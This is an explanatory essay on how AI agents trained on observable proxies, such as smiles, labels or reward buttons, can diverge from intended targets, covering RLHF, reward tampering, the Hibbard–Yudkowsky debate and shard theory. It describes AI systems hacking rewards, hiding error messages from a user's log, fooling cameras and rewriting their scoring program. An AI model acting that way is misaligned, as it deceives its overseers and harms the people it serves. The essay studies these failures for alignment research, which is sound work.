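# How agents come to value what they cannot observe, and how observable proxies diverge from the target

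## What it means to value something that cannot be observed

People cannot directly observe much of what they care about. A parent who wants a child to be happy sees the child's face, hears their tone of voice, and infers happiness from these signs. Artificial agents are in a similar position, since engineers usually train them with a number that a person or program computes from what it can observe. An agent trained this way may come to pursue what its makers had in mind or the observable signs of it. The difference is easy to miss as long as pursuing the signs also achieves what the makers wanted.

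*The Pointers Problem*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a person who wants others to be happy, including people they will never meet, and would not settle for others merely looking happy. The *target* is the state of the world that someone means to value. A *proxy* is an observable quantity that usually goes with the target, such as a smile or a satisfaction rating. Happiness itself is a *latent variable*, a quantity that an observer can only infer from observations. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that tracking latent variables is useful to agents because these variables often give a simpler description of the world, which allows better prediction and control.

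### An assistant that sees only smiles

Suppose a company builds a household assistant that is meant to make its owner happy, adapting the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness. The assistant has a camera, which shows nothing about the owner's mood except whether the owner is smiling.

A happy owner smiles with probability 0.9 and an unhappy one with probability 0.1. The assistant can help the owner, which makes the owner happy with probability 0.8, or ignore the owner, who is then happy with probability 0.3. To get the chance of a smile, add up the two moods:

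- after helping, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- after ignoring, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

An assistant that counts smiles will therefore help, as the company wanted. If *h* is the chance that the owner is happy, the chance of a smile is 0.1 + 0.8*h*, which rises whenever *h* rises. So the assistant will correctly rank any two actions that affect smiles only through mood.

Real faces indicate emotion less reliably than these figures. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*, pooled studies of six basic emotions and found an average correlation of only 0.30 between the intensity of the emotion people reported and the intensity of the expression that theory predicts. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, interpreted the same data differently, noting that the association is large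 by the standards of social psychology. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, filmed 163 people recounting episodes of 22 positive emotions and found that smiling was a distinctive feature of only eight.

A sign can be weak without being misleading. If happy owners smiled half the time and unhappy ones a fifth of the time, the assistant would see a smile with probability 0.44 after helping an owner and 0.29 after ignoring one. It would need more observations to tell the two actions apart, but it would still end up helping.

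A smile becomes a less reliable sign of happiness when something other than mood can produce it. Suppose the assistant discovers a third action, asking the owner to smile. Owners smile 95% of the time when asked, but they are happy only 30% of the time, the same rate as when the assistant ignores them. The last column below assumes that owners are equally likely to smile on request whether or not they are happy.

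| Action | Owner is happy | Owner smiles | Owner is happy, given a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Ignore | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Ask for a smile | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

An assistant that maximises smiles now switches from helping to asking. Across 100 occasions, it gains 21 smiles, but the owner is happy on 50 fewer occasions. This is a *divergence*, in which an action raises the proxy but leaves the target unchanged or lowers it.

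The range of actions widened, but the camera and the scoring stayed the same. The Alignment Forum article *environmental goals* makes the same point with an agent whose overseer presses a reward button on seeing an apricot on a plate. While placing an apricot there is the only way to get the button pressed, learning to earn the reward and learning to serve apricots are the same thing. A more capable agent has other ways to get the button pressed. Taylor et al. (2016) distinguish sensory goals, which concern what a system perceives, from environmental goals, which concern what is so, and say that sensory goals can be useful proxies for environmental ones.

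*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this pattern relative to a base policy, meaning some reference way of behaving. A quantity is a proxy if it correlates with the true objective under the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true objective below its level under the base policy. The smile example fits this definition if the base policy is to help half the time and ignore the owner the other half. Under that policy, smiles and happiness correlate at about 0.80, and the owner is happy 55% of the time. If the assistant always asks, the correlation drops to zero and the owner is happy 30% of the time.

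Another assistant has a better *world model*, the part of an agent that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. In its model, either the owner's mood or a request can cause a smile. It infers that a smile after a request is almost no evidence about mood, estimates a 0.30 chance that the owner is happy after being asked to smile, and keeps helping.

That result depends on two things. First, the assistant has to aim for the happiness in its model. An assistant that used the same model to maximise smiles would ask for them all the more confidently, since it would correctly predict that asking works. Second, the model has to be right about what causes smiles. If mood were the only cause, no action could produce smiles more than 90% of the time, so a rate of 95% suggests that there is another cause. If owners smiled only 85% of the time when asked, the rate would not suggest this.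 An assistant that took mood to be the only cause would then infer that asking makes owners happy about 94% of the time, and would ask even though it aims for happiness. To correct the mistake, it would need other evidence, perhaps what the owner says an hour later.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses a training design in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the hidden state, not on the raw observations. Under the paper's assumptions, a suitably designed agent has no incentive to feed itself false input, because input it knows to be false does not change its beliefs. According to the paper, the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. The observations must also at least sometimes reveal whether the task is done, because a belief contains no more information than the history it is based on.

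### Reinforcement learning and RLHF

In practice, the assistant would acquire its tendency to maximise something through training, most likely through *reinforcement learning*. At each step the agent observes something, chooses an action and receives a number, the *reward signal*, and training makes actions that lead to high reward more likely. The agent isn't told which action is correct and has to learn by trying. The *evaluator* produces the reward signal, and may be a person, a program or, in an animal, an innate circuit. For the household assistant, it could be a program that outputs 1 when the camera shows a smile and 0 otherwise. The average reward would then settle near 0.74 for helping and 0.34 for ignoring, so the assistant would learn to help, unless it happened to try asking, which would bring more reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that such an agent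 can always observe its reward signal but may observe only part of everything else. Some textbooks identify the signal with the goal, while others treat it as limited and perhaps distorted information about the goal. On the second view, the smile program is a poor source of information.

For many tasks nobody can write down a program that scores success. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, puts people's judgements in its place. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps for language models: train a model that can follow users' requests, collect human preferences and fit a *reward model* to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The preferences are often choices between two outputs. The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of choosing output A over output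 B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, about 88%. Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. There are then two proxies between the agent and the target, since the judgement stands in for the target and the reward model stands in for the judgement. Lambert writes that RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Such checks remove the human rater, but passing a test is only a sign that the software works.

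Neither method installs a goal directly. Training changes an agent's behaviour, and whatever the trained agent ends up steering towards is its *learned value*, which may differ from both the reward signal and the target. (This is different from the "value function" in reinforcement learning textbooks, which predicts future reward.) Suppose that during training the assistant only ever helps or ignores. It might come to steer towards smiles, a happy owner, or finished chores. Any of these would make it help, so we can't tell from its behaviour in training which one it has acquired. If it then gets the chance to ask for a smile, a smile-seeking assistant will behave differently from the other two. But if the smile program keeps issuing rewards, training will push those two towards asking as well if they ever try it.

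### Three places where sight can fail

*Partial observability* means seeing only part of the state that the target depends on. The agent, the evaluator or the designer can have this problem, and solving it for one may not help the others.

A target can be hidden from the agent's own senses. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, point out that a language model receives text, clicks and other surface signals, while the user's beliefs, goals and feelings stay latent. Systems typically handle this by keeping a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, and updating it as observations arrive. Two histories can end in the same observation and still call for different beliefs. In the household example, a smile after help means happiness with probability 0.97, while a smile after a request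 means it with probability 0.30. A reward model that uses only the current camera frame must give both smiles the same score. One that uses beliefs can distinguish them, but only as well as the accuracy of those beliefs allows, and an agent working from an imperfect model may compound its errors over time.

The evaluator may have a poor view even when the agent sees everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software for a user, who later compares records of different attempts. The installation fails in two attempts, but in one of them the assistant redirects the error message so that it doesn't appear in the log the user sees. A clean log is ambiguous, because the assistant may have hidden a failure or may have left the system alone. A user who reads it optimistically will prefer the attempt with the hidden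 error, and training on that preference rewards hiding errors. Lang and colleagues show more generally that when the human sees only part of what happens, RLHF favours behaviour that looks good given what the human sees and believes. They also prove that under certain conditions this must lead to misleading behaviour. Giving the household assistant a better camera would not solve this problem if the program that scores it still looked only at the owner's mouth.

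A designer has to say in advance what counts as success. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to cross dirt and grass to reach a goal, and who forgets that lava might exist. The designer collects sensor readings from the three familiar kinds of ground (dirt, grass and the goal) and fits a rule that turns readings into reward. When the robot meets lava, the rule still gives a number, but an arbitrary one, and a robot that maximises it may well drive in. This can happen even if the sensors detect the lava, because the designer did not account for it when defining the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers commonly choose a measure that suits the usual range of behaviour they have in mind. Average vehicle speed, for example, is a reasonable measure of traffic flow while people drive as they normally do. Similarly, the company that scored its assistant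 by smiles had considered that the assistant might help people or ignore them, but not that it might ask them to smile.

The *perceptual basis* of a judgement is the set of observations and inferences that an agent or evaluator uses to tell whether the target holds. It is worth specifying separately for each party.

### Hidden states, other minds and distant results

Targets also go unobserved for different reasons, and the reason affects how far anyone can check a proxy. Some targets, such as the failed installation and the apricot on the plate, are physical states that happen to be out of view. Someone with enough access can inspect the full log or pick up the fruit, so an experimenter can measure exactly how far the proxy diverges from the target.

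Other minds cannot be inspected this way. *The Pointers Problem* observes that what people value can depend on what goes on inside things that look the same from outside, such as a smile and a fixed grin. The research on facial expressions has the same problem. Its correlation of 0.30 is between faces and what people reported feeling, so it checks one observable sign against another. That may be the best anyone can do, but it means that a study of an agent serving someone's happiness usually compares a proxy that is easy to measure with a more careful one.

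An agent may also be unable to observe a result because it is far away or has not happened yet. Someone else may know whether a stranger abroad, or a friend who went missing ten years ago, is happy, but the person who cares about them does not. A rater who scores advice today does not see how it turns out next year. Waiting or sending someone to look would settle some of these cases, though often too late to help with training.

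*The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, the wish refers only to something in that person's world model, and better observation will not find anything outside the model for the wish to refer to.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Thought experiments, such as the request for a smile, can show that two goals that agree in everyday circumstances are different, but not how often the difference matters. Theories of learning propose how a history of reward becomes a learned value, and they need testing. Theorems are certain within their assumptions, which real evaluators and agents may or may not satisfy. People and animals are the best evidence that creatures can come to care about what they never observe, though nobody controlled their training and it differs a good deal from a machine's. Researchers can measure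 divergence in controlled experiments with artificial agents because they usually build the environment and know the true state, but these experiments are simpler than the real world. Deployed systems show what happens at full scale, where causes are hard to isolate and the target is often as hidden from the researcher as from everyone else. Trials of remedies can show that a better-informed evaluator, or a reading taken from the agent's own world model, reduces divergence, but mostly on tasks where someone can check the answer and the remedy is least needed.

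## Thought experiments about valuing happiness and valuing smiles

The household assistant is a small version of a proposal for much more powerful machines. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) argued that laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories would not keep such machines safe, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could find loopholes. Hibbard thought machines needed emotions to guide their learning, and that their basic emotion should be love for all humans.

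To build this, engineers would first make fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex ones, so that human happiness reinforced the complex machines' behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The complex machines could also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as values. Hibbard warned against reducing happiness to a single number. A machine that maximised average happiness, for example, might earn reward from the deaths of unhappy people.

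### Mannequins and smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that Hibbard's machine could meet its goal by giving people a drug that causes euphoria, or by making an enormous number of microscopic mannequins. The machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins.

Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions, rather than only chasing whatever satisfies it at the moment. That model would connect happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. Babies first love their mothers for warmth, milk and smiles, and come to value much more about them as they learn. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but that his model of the world gave him no reason to replace her with a doll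 and a tape recording.

Hibbard's marriage is some evidence that a person can start by responding to simple signs and come to care about what they indicate. Whether a machine would do the same depends on what it uses its model for. A machine that understood family life and friendship might also know that mannequins are easier to produce. If it aimed for the recogniser's approval, a better model would only help it find the mannequins. Similarly, a better model makes a smile-counting assistant more confident about asking for smiles.

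The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted the proposal and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and a molecular picture would not fool it. He added that Yudkowsky was criticising an old version of the plan, and that in a 2004 version the recogniser kept learning, with its judgements reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky maintained that the problem applied to supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and reinforcement in general. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had not shown this and was relying on examples that fail trivially.

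### Why a better recogniser may not be enough

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in *Magical Categories* (2008), which begins with a story that may not be true. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It sorts another 100 photos perfectly, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tries it. The researchers had taken all their tank photos on cloudy days and all their forest photos on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The second 100 photos had the same flaw, so they did not expose the mistake.

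Hibbard had said that telling a molecular smiley face from a person is trivial. Yudkowsky agreed that this is easy, but pointed out that a recogniser also has to classify the new object as a smile or not a smile. Suppose its positive examples are three human smiles and its negative examples are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. These examples fit both a concept of "smile" that includes molecular smiley faces and one that excludes them. Which concept the recogniser learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the assumptions that favour one generalisation over another.

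Yudkowsky argued that people find the right answer obvious because they know what they want the machine to do. Someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. What counts as a smile depends on the sorter's purpose, and a machine can learn little about that purpose from labelled photos.

This argument shows that examples alone cannot determine a concept. But it applies to every learner, including people, and people mostly agree about which things are smiles. A recogniser with an inductive bias similar to ours might agree with us too, so the existence of a bad concept that fits the examples does not mean the system is likely to learn that concept.

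The second argument in *Magical Categories* assumes that Hibbard could give a machine a perfect concept of a human smile. A weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but a powerful one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. Better smile recognition would not help, because these would be smiles on human faces.

Hibbard could reply that he had proposed to recognise happiness, with smiles as only part of the evidence. A good enough recogniser would not reward a face wired to smile. The euphoria drug is a harder case, because the people who take it might really be happy. If the target is happiness, the drug may cause no divergence, but if the target is the kind of life Hibbard described, with friends, freedom and meaningful work, the drug could raise happiness while destroying the rest.

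### What each side has to assume

Hibbard's original plan requires the recogniser to stay accurate about everything the machine can bring about, including things that did not exist when engineers trained the recogniser. This is difficult because the recogniser is simpler than the machine and stays fixed while the machine keeps learning. The 2004 version removes this weakness but creates another, since the machine could influence the people whose agreement trains the recogniser. Hibbard's reply about world models also requires the machine to end up valuing happiness rather than a positive result from the recogniser.

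Yudkowsky's argument depends on three assumptions. The first, which some theories of learning dispute, is that reinforcement produces a machine that pursues whatever the recogniser rewards. The second is that the recogniser scores something else at least as highly as happy people, and that this takes fewer resources to produce. The third is that the machine can produce it without anyone stopping it. His prediction of good behaviour followed by disaster depends on the third assumption, because the machine behaves well only while it lacks the power to do anything else.

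In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2014, Hibbard (2015) conceded part of the objection. He wrote that his 2001 proposal might cause machines to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. This concession covers the wired faces but not the molecular pictures, which would have to fool the recogniser.

His replacement design uses people's present values to judge the future. One system observes people and learns a model of the world, including the people in it, but does not act on that model. A second system uses the model to simulate possible futures, lets simulated versions of today's people explore each one, and asks them to score it between 0 and 1. It then works towards futures with a high average score.

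The system's choice depends on whether present or future people give the scores. Suppose the system could operate on everyone's brain so that they would rate their new lives at 1, while people today would rate that future at 0.1 and a future of ordinary help at 0.8. A system that maximised future people's scores would operate, but Hibbard's system would choose ordinary help because it uses the values people held before it started, which it cannot change. The design still depends on an accurate model and on the simulated people noticing what matters in the futures they explore.

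### Labels and the things they label

Any recogniser that learns from examples also has to infer what the labels refer to. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an explanatory article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives an example in which trainers hold a glove in front of a webcam and press a button to mark it as a positive example. The trainers mean the glove, but the system receives only an image and a button press. If it learns to seek images of gloves, it can achieve its goal by setting up a monitor that shows one. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a more serious case, in which someone who wants a cure for cancer shows the system healthy patients, but the system sees a pattern of pixels.

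The trainers therefore want a concept of whatever causes the image. But the image and the label have many causes. In Arbital's main example, one person puts strawberries on a pedestal and another presses a button on seeing one there. Three different concepts fit the training examples:

- there is a strawberry on the pedestal
- the second person believes that there is a strawberry on the pedestal
- something presses the button

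Once the system can act for itself, it can satisfy the second concept with a convincing plastic strawberry and the third with a small robot that presses the button.

Arbital argues that if the system understands enough about people, a concept closer to the button press should fit the labels better, because the labeller sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the trainers label 1,000 objects, and ten of these are plastic strawberries that fool the labeller. The concept of a real strawberry gets those ten labels wrong, while the concept of what the labeller takes for a strawberry gets them right. If the system assumes that 1% of labels are random slips, each plastic strawberry favours the labeller concept by a factor of 0.99/0.01, or 99, and all ten together favour it by a factor of about 10^20.

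A preference for simple concepts could outweigh this evidence. If every extra bit of description halves a concept's prior probability, the strawberry concept remains more probable as long as the labeller concept takes at least 67 more bits to describe. A model of human perception written from scratch would take far more than that. But a system that already had such a model for predicting people might need only a few bits to refer to it. The strawberry concept could therefore be more probable while the system knew little about people and less probable later. If the labeller made no mistakes, the labels would fit both concepts equally well, and the simpler concept would be more probable.

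Adding a second labeller to catch the fakes gives the system one more person to model and perhaps deceive. Experimenting does not help either, because if the system presses the button itself to find out whether that counts, the label comes back positive. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about an idealised agent, which may infer that the sending of the reward satisfied people, and no observation can refute this inference.

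Arbital suggests several approaches. The system could stick to plans that closely resemble the training examples, even buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. It could describe the competing concepts and ask which one people meant. Designers could also forbid the strawberry concept from depending on the system's model of the labeller. That restriction might fail if the system's concept of a strawberry became so detailed that it included, in effect, whatever makes people think something is a strawberry.

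### Values that refer to a person's own world model

Strawberry trainers can at least pick up the thing that they are trying to point to. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* considers what happens when people's values are about latent variables in their own world models. Wentworth represents a person as an ideal reasoner who chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[ u(X) | do(A = a) ]

Here X stands for all the variables in the person's world model, and u(X) for how much the person values each possible setting of those variables. E is the expected value according to the person's model, and "do" means that the person sets the action A rather than observing it. Most of the variables in X are latent, including trees and other people's happiness.

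The person does not need to calculate all of u(X) to make a decision. If u(X) is a sum with one term for each person's happiness, someone deciding whether to visit a neighbour may only need to compare the neighbour's term with and without the visit. The sum also includes the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai, but the person may never estimate it or even think about it.

When an AI tries to help a person, the variables that the person values may match nothing in the AI's model, or nothing in the world. If the AI plans with the person's model, its predictions will be wrong wherever the person is wrong. The AI could plan with its own model instead, but the person's values may not be defined in it.

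Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person gives a low rank to worlds whose pictures include mass graves, but most evidence of mass killing is not in the pictures. The AI learns to avoid worlds where mass graves appear in the news, so it favours killings that stay hidden. Hibbard's simulated people could make the same mistake if they explored a future without coming across its victims. People could instead rank the AI's possible actions, but they may be unable to predict the results. Some actions may not fit into their world model, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern person's.

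People's behavior also gives limited evidence about what they value. If someone gives a dollar to one of ten people, we learn which recipient they preferred but not how they would rank the other nine. Wentworth also showed, in the essay's comments, that any values over latent variables have an equivalent over observations and actions, found by replacing u(X) with its expected value given what the person has observed and done. For example, an assistant that values its owner's happiness would act exactly like one that values a smile after help at 0.97 and a smile after a request at 0.30, with corresponding values for when the owner does not smile, so we could not tell the two apart by watching them.

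One commenter doubted that finding the right variable was hard, since an advanced AI would understand what people mean in English. Wentworth replied that the AI might understand and still do something else. If its training rewards it for getting a person to push a button, it may know exactly what fusion generator the person wants and still supply a design whose side effects appear only after the push. The commenter called this a separate problem of motivation, because an alien could share our concept of happiness without caring about it. For Wentworth, the pointers problem is to specify what people want well enough that a system following the specification would do what they want.

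A later commenter argued that systems like GPT-4 had largely settled the matter, since a robot running on one will pass the butter when asked. This is good evidence that such systems connect words to everyday objects. But the person asking can see the butter and would soon notice a misunderstanding, so the example is weaker evidence about targets that nobody present can check.

Several people thought the example of happy ghosts was harmless, because an AI that served such a wish would at worst waste some effort. Abram Demski, who had written about the problem before Wentworth, offered a harder case, in which a person justifies almost everything by whether it makes their ancestors happy and believes the ancestors are still around to feel it. If that belief is false, most of the person's values are about something that doesn't exist. Demski suggested that the AI should learn how people themselves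 would want to revise their concepts in such cases. Another commenter replied that happiness does not have to be a basic feature of the universe for someone to want more of it. Demski agreed, and said the worry is about AI designs that replace human concepts with more accurate ones.

Some commenters denied that people care about the true state of things, and said people want their friends to be truly happy because a pretence would eventually break down. Wentworth's review of the essay offers a case against this view, in which someone pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. They would care whether the engraver really did it, although they might never find out. If this reaction is common, fear of later discovery cannot fully explain it. However, the case appeals to intuition, and nobody in the discussion tested it.

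Another review of the essay sketches a way to preserve a person's values when their world model changes. Each new hypothesis about the world comes with a translation into the person's original categories, and their values apply to the translated description. A person who learns chemistry can still want clean water, because the chemical description translates into "clean water". The reviewer, like Demski, wants the AI to start from the person's beliefs as well as their values, so that its plans make sense from the person's point of view. The AI could still outperform the person with better sources of information and more computing power. Wentworth expects many concepts to carry over without special treatment. Trees are a recurring pattern in the world, and recognising them helps anyone make predictions, so a very different mind would probably notice them too.

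### Judging plans by present values

Even an AI with the right specification could go wrong if it could change that specification. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) contrasts two kinds of agent. One predicts the reward it will receive and plans to maximise it. The other, an *observation-utility agent*, uses its present utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) to judge the futures it predicts. To illustrate the difference, the table shows how three versions of the household assistant score each plan: one predicts its reward, one applies today's smile program to the camera images it expects, and one values the owner's happiness in its world model. In the last two plans, the assistant otherwise ignores the owner.

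| Plan | Predicted reward | Today's smile program | Happiness in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the owner | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Ask for a smile | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Put a photo of a smile in front of the camera | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Rewrite the program so that it always outputs 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The assistant that predicts its reward has a good reason to rewrite the program. The assistant that uses today's program does not, because today's program would score the rewrite by its result, an ignored owner who smiles 34% of the time. That assistant would still choose the photo. Judging plans by present values removes the incentive to tamper with the scoring rule, but the rule may still measure the wrong thing.

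The assistant in the last column also avoids the photo. Hibbard proposed this kind of agent in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, beginning with the example of his own dogs. He could not see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he cared about the dogs and not about what he saw, he had a reason to avoid anything that would deceive him about them.

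Hibbard then proved a small result along these lines. In a toy world with three variables, each true or false, an agent can observe two and scores a point when its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its observations. The agent can infer the third variable correctly 99% of the time with genuine observations but only 50% of the time with overwritten ones, so it chooses not to overwrite them. The result holds only if the world is partly random, because in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything.

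Hibbard's designer specifies the goal as "the variable that the agent does not observe", which works because the learned model contains exactly one such variable. For a goal like "John Smith is healthy", the designer would have to find both John Smith and health in the agent's learned model.

Demski considers an AI that learns a model of the world, with people labelling some of the modelled situations as successful bridge-building. Putting a video of a bridge in front of the camera no longer counts as success, because the modelled situation contains no bridge. Yet the concept "situations that people labelled as bridge-building when training this system" fits the labels at least as well as "bridge-building" does. Further negative examples cannot rule it out, because it fits every new label too.

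Demski suggests having people judge the concepts themselves, perhaps by classifying imaginary worlds in which bridges exist but nobody labels them. The two concepts give different results for those worlds. People would first need to understand what the AI's model represents. Research on *eliciting latent knowledge* tries to solve this problem by getting a system to report what it believes.

### From possibility to frequency

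The smiley-face and plastic-strawberry examples show that good behaviour in training does not prove that a system has the right goal. They also identify conditions under which it could have the wrong one, such as a flawed recogniser or a new way to produce the label. They don't show how often systems learn the wrong goal. The tank story has the same limit, since its point would hold even if nobody had ever trained such a network. To find out how often it happens, researchers have to train systems and observe what they do. Arbital describes a suitable test, in which an algorithm learns a goal from examples and then gains the ability to fool its own senses. The test is whether it uses that ability or continues to pursue the real object.

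## Theories of how rewarding a proxy forms a value

In arguing against Hibbard's machine, Yudkowsky assumed that a machine comes to pursue whatever its recogniser rewards. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, challenged other researchers to justify that assumption in a simple case. A trainer watches a robot through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever something the robot does makes the trainer smile. The robot runs on a large neural network that already contains a good deal of information about the world, and its training gets harder until it is generally intelligent. Turner asked what the robot would then value.

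People commonly answered that the robot would either overpower the trainer and press the button forever or paralyse the trainer's face into a smile. Turner thought the first outcome improbable. The second seemed speculative because it assumes that training leaves the robot with one dominant value, and that this value happens to match a category people use.

Turner guessed that the robot would develop many tendencies, each active in certain situations and steering it towards something that had accompanied reward in the past. For example, it might tell a joke whenever it was near a person. These tendencies need not make the robot value smiles, happiness or reward. Turner was 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent whose values, after it has reflected on them, concern only familiar quantities such as the number of happy people. The agent would probably also value odder quantities,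 such as how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room. Turner expected something to go wrong, but did not know what.

*Shard Theory*, an overview of a research programme that develops this view, explains how such tendencies could form. In its main example, a baby gets a lollipop onto its tongue more or less by accident. A crude innate rule then strengthens whatever the brain was doing shortly before, including noticing a red disc and reaching for it. If crying brings a lollipop within reach, the tendency to cry in that situation grows too. A *shard* is a cluster of tendencies like these. Random twitches also gain a little strength, but they fade because they do not reliably lead to reward. Every proxy that the learner can represent and that brings some extra reward gains lasting influence.

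The household assistant with the smile program could acquire tendencies to tell jokes, wash dishes and fetch slippers. The reward signal would explain these tendencies, but the assistant would not have to aim for reward. The overview compares this to people who know how strongly heroin would activate their reward circuits and avoid it for that reason. According to the overview, the theory does not explain well how people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, and is probably wrong.

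### Whether training favours a few simple goals

Wentworth, who wrote *The Pointers Problem*, replied to Turner that training favours compact policies as well as high-reward ones. A large network has more parameters than it needs. If a policy uses only a few of them, the rest can take any value, so many settings of the network produce that policy and training is more likely to find one. For example, if a small network's parameters total 1,000 bits, a policy that fixes 300 bits is compatible with 2^700 settings, and one that fixes 320 bits with 2^680. A random draw is therefore about a million times as likely to produce the 300-bit policy.

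A long list of tendencies takes more space than a general method for solving problems plus a simple goal. Wentworth therefore expected the robot to have a few simple values, probably fewer than the tens of simple proxies that he thinks generate human values. Any quantity as simple as smiles or button presses could become one of these values if it tracked reward almost perfectly during training, so he did not claim that those two in particular would.

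Turner objected that working out the best action from scratch every time is slow, and that a network could instead store what worked before. Many networks pass information through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much they can search before acting, although Turner's robot could carry memory from one step to the next. Early habits might also earn so much reward that training would do little to produce a planner. Turner added that people are generally intelligent but do not search for the best way to maximise some simple quantity whenever they act.

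Another participant agreed with Wentworth at first but later changed their mind. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, improves the network in small steps from a starting point. It tends to settle where small changes to the parameters make little difference, and a bundle of habits might meet that condition as well as a short program. The calculation with random draws may therefore be a poor guide to what training finds.

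Goals can also vary between situations without taking much space to represent. Someone who likes winning wants a checkmate in chess and a goal in football. We could describe this person as having a single goal of winning, which they adapt to each game, or as having a compact rule that generates a new goal for each game. The participants disagreed about whether these descriptions really differ. They can differ in an unfamiliar situation, where we can predict what the person will try to do from a fixed goal, but can predict it from a rule only if we know how the rule extends to that situation.

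Wentworth then restated the argument without the word "search". In this version, varied tasks should produce a general problem-solver that can be given almost any goal, much as people can take on almost any job. It could use stored solutions and rules of thumb. Turner replied that this was roughly what he had in mind. This leaves open which goals the problem-solver receives, and a compact problem-solver could still pursue a long list of goals.

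Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to expect a single goal: a goal that applies everywhere gains strength in more situations. If training spreads 1,000 episodes evenly over ten kinds of task, a habit that suits one kind can gain strength in only 100 of them, while a general pattern can gain strength in all 1,000. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that general patterns have an advantage on new tasks, for which the agent has no habits yet. But if developers use only a handful of ways to compute reward, an agent with one motive for each could earn as much reward as an agent with a single goal. Habits are also quicker to use, which may favour them.

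*Physics of RL* models this argument mathematically. On each attempt at a task, the agent either reasons about how to get reward or it doesn't. Each approach's success rate improves with practice, and practice on one task partly carries over to others. On a single task, reasoning about reward can win if it starts out more successful and the alternative doesn't catch up quickly, or if it improves much faster.

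The more kinds of task there are in training, the rarer reasoning about reward can be at the start and still come to dominate. This result assumes that such reasoning earns more reward on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. It also assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help an agent that reasons about reward, which the essay calls unrealistic. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training may therefore favour general abilities without favouring reward as a goal.

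### How a nearby cause can become the goal

Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* describes an agent that starts with tendencies like those Turner describes and ends up with something closer to Wentworth's unified goal. The model represents the environment as a *causal graph*, a set of variables (nodes) with arrows from causes to effects. The agent observes some nodes, infers others and chooses its actions, and its reward depends on certain *reward nodes*. Training is greedy, meaning that each small change is selected because it improves performance immediately, regardless of its effect on later changes.

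A version for the household assistant needs only three nodes. A tidy kitchen makes the owner more likely to smile, and a smile makes the program issue a reward. The assistant can affect the smile and the reward only through the kitchen.

At first the assistant's world model contains dishes and worktops but no reward program, so the assistant cannot aim for reward. Training can still give it a habit of washing up when it sees dirty dishes, because washing up is often rewarded. Ruthenis calls such habits *heuristics*. The assistant has no record of why it has this habit.

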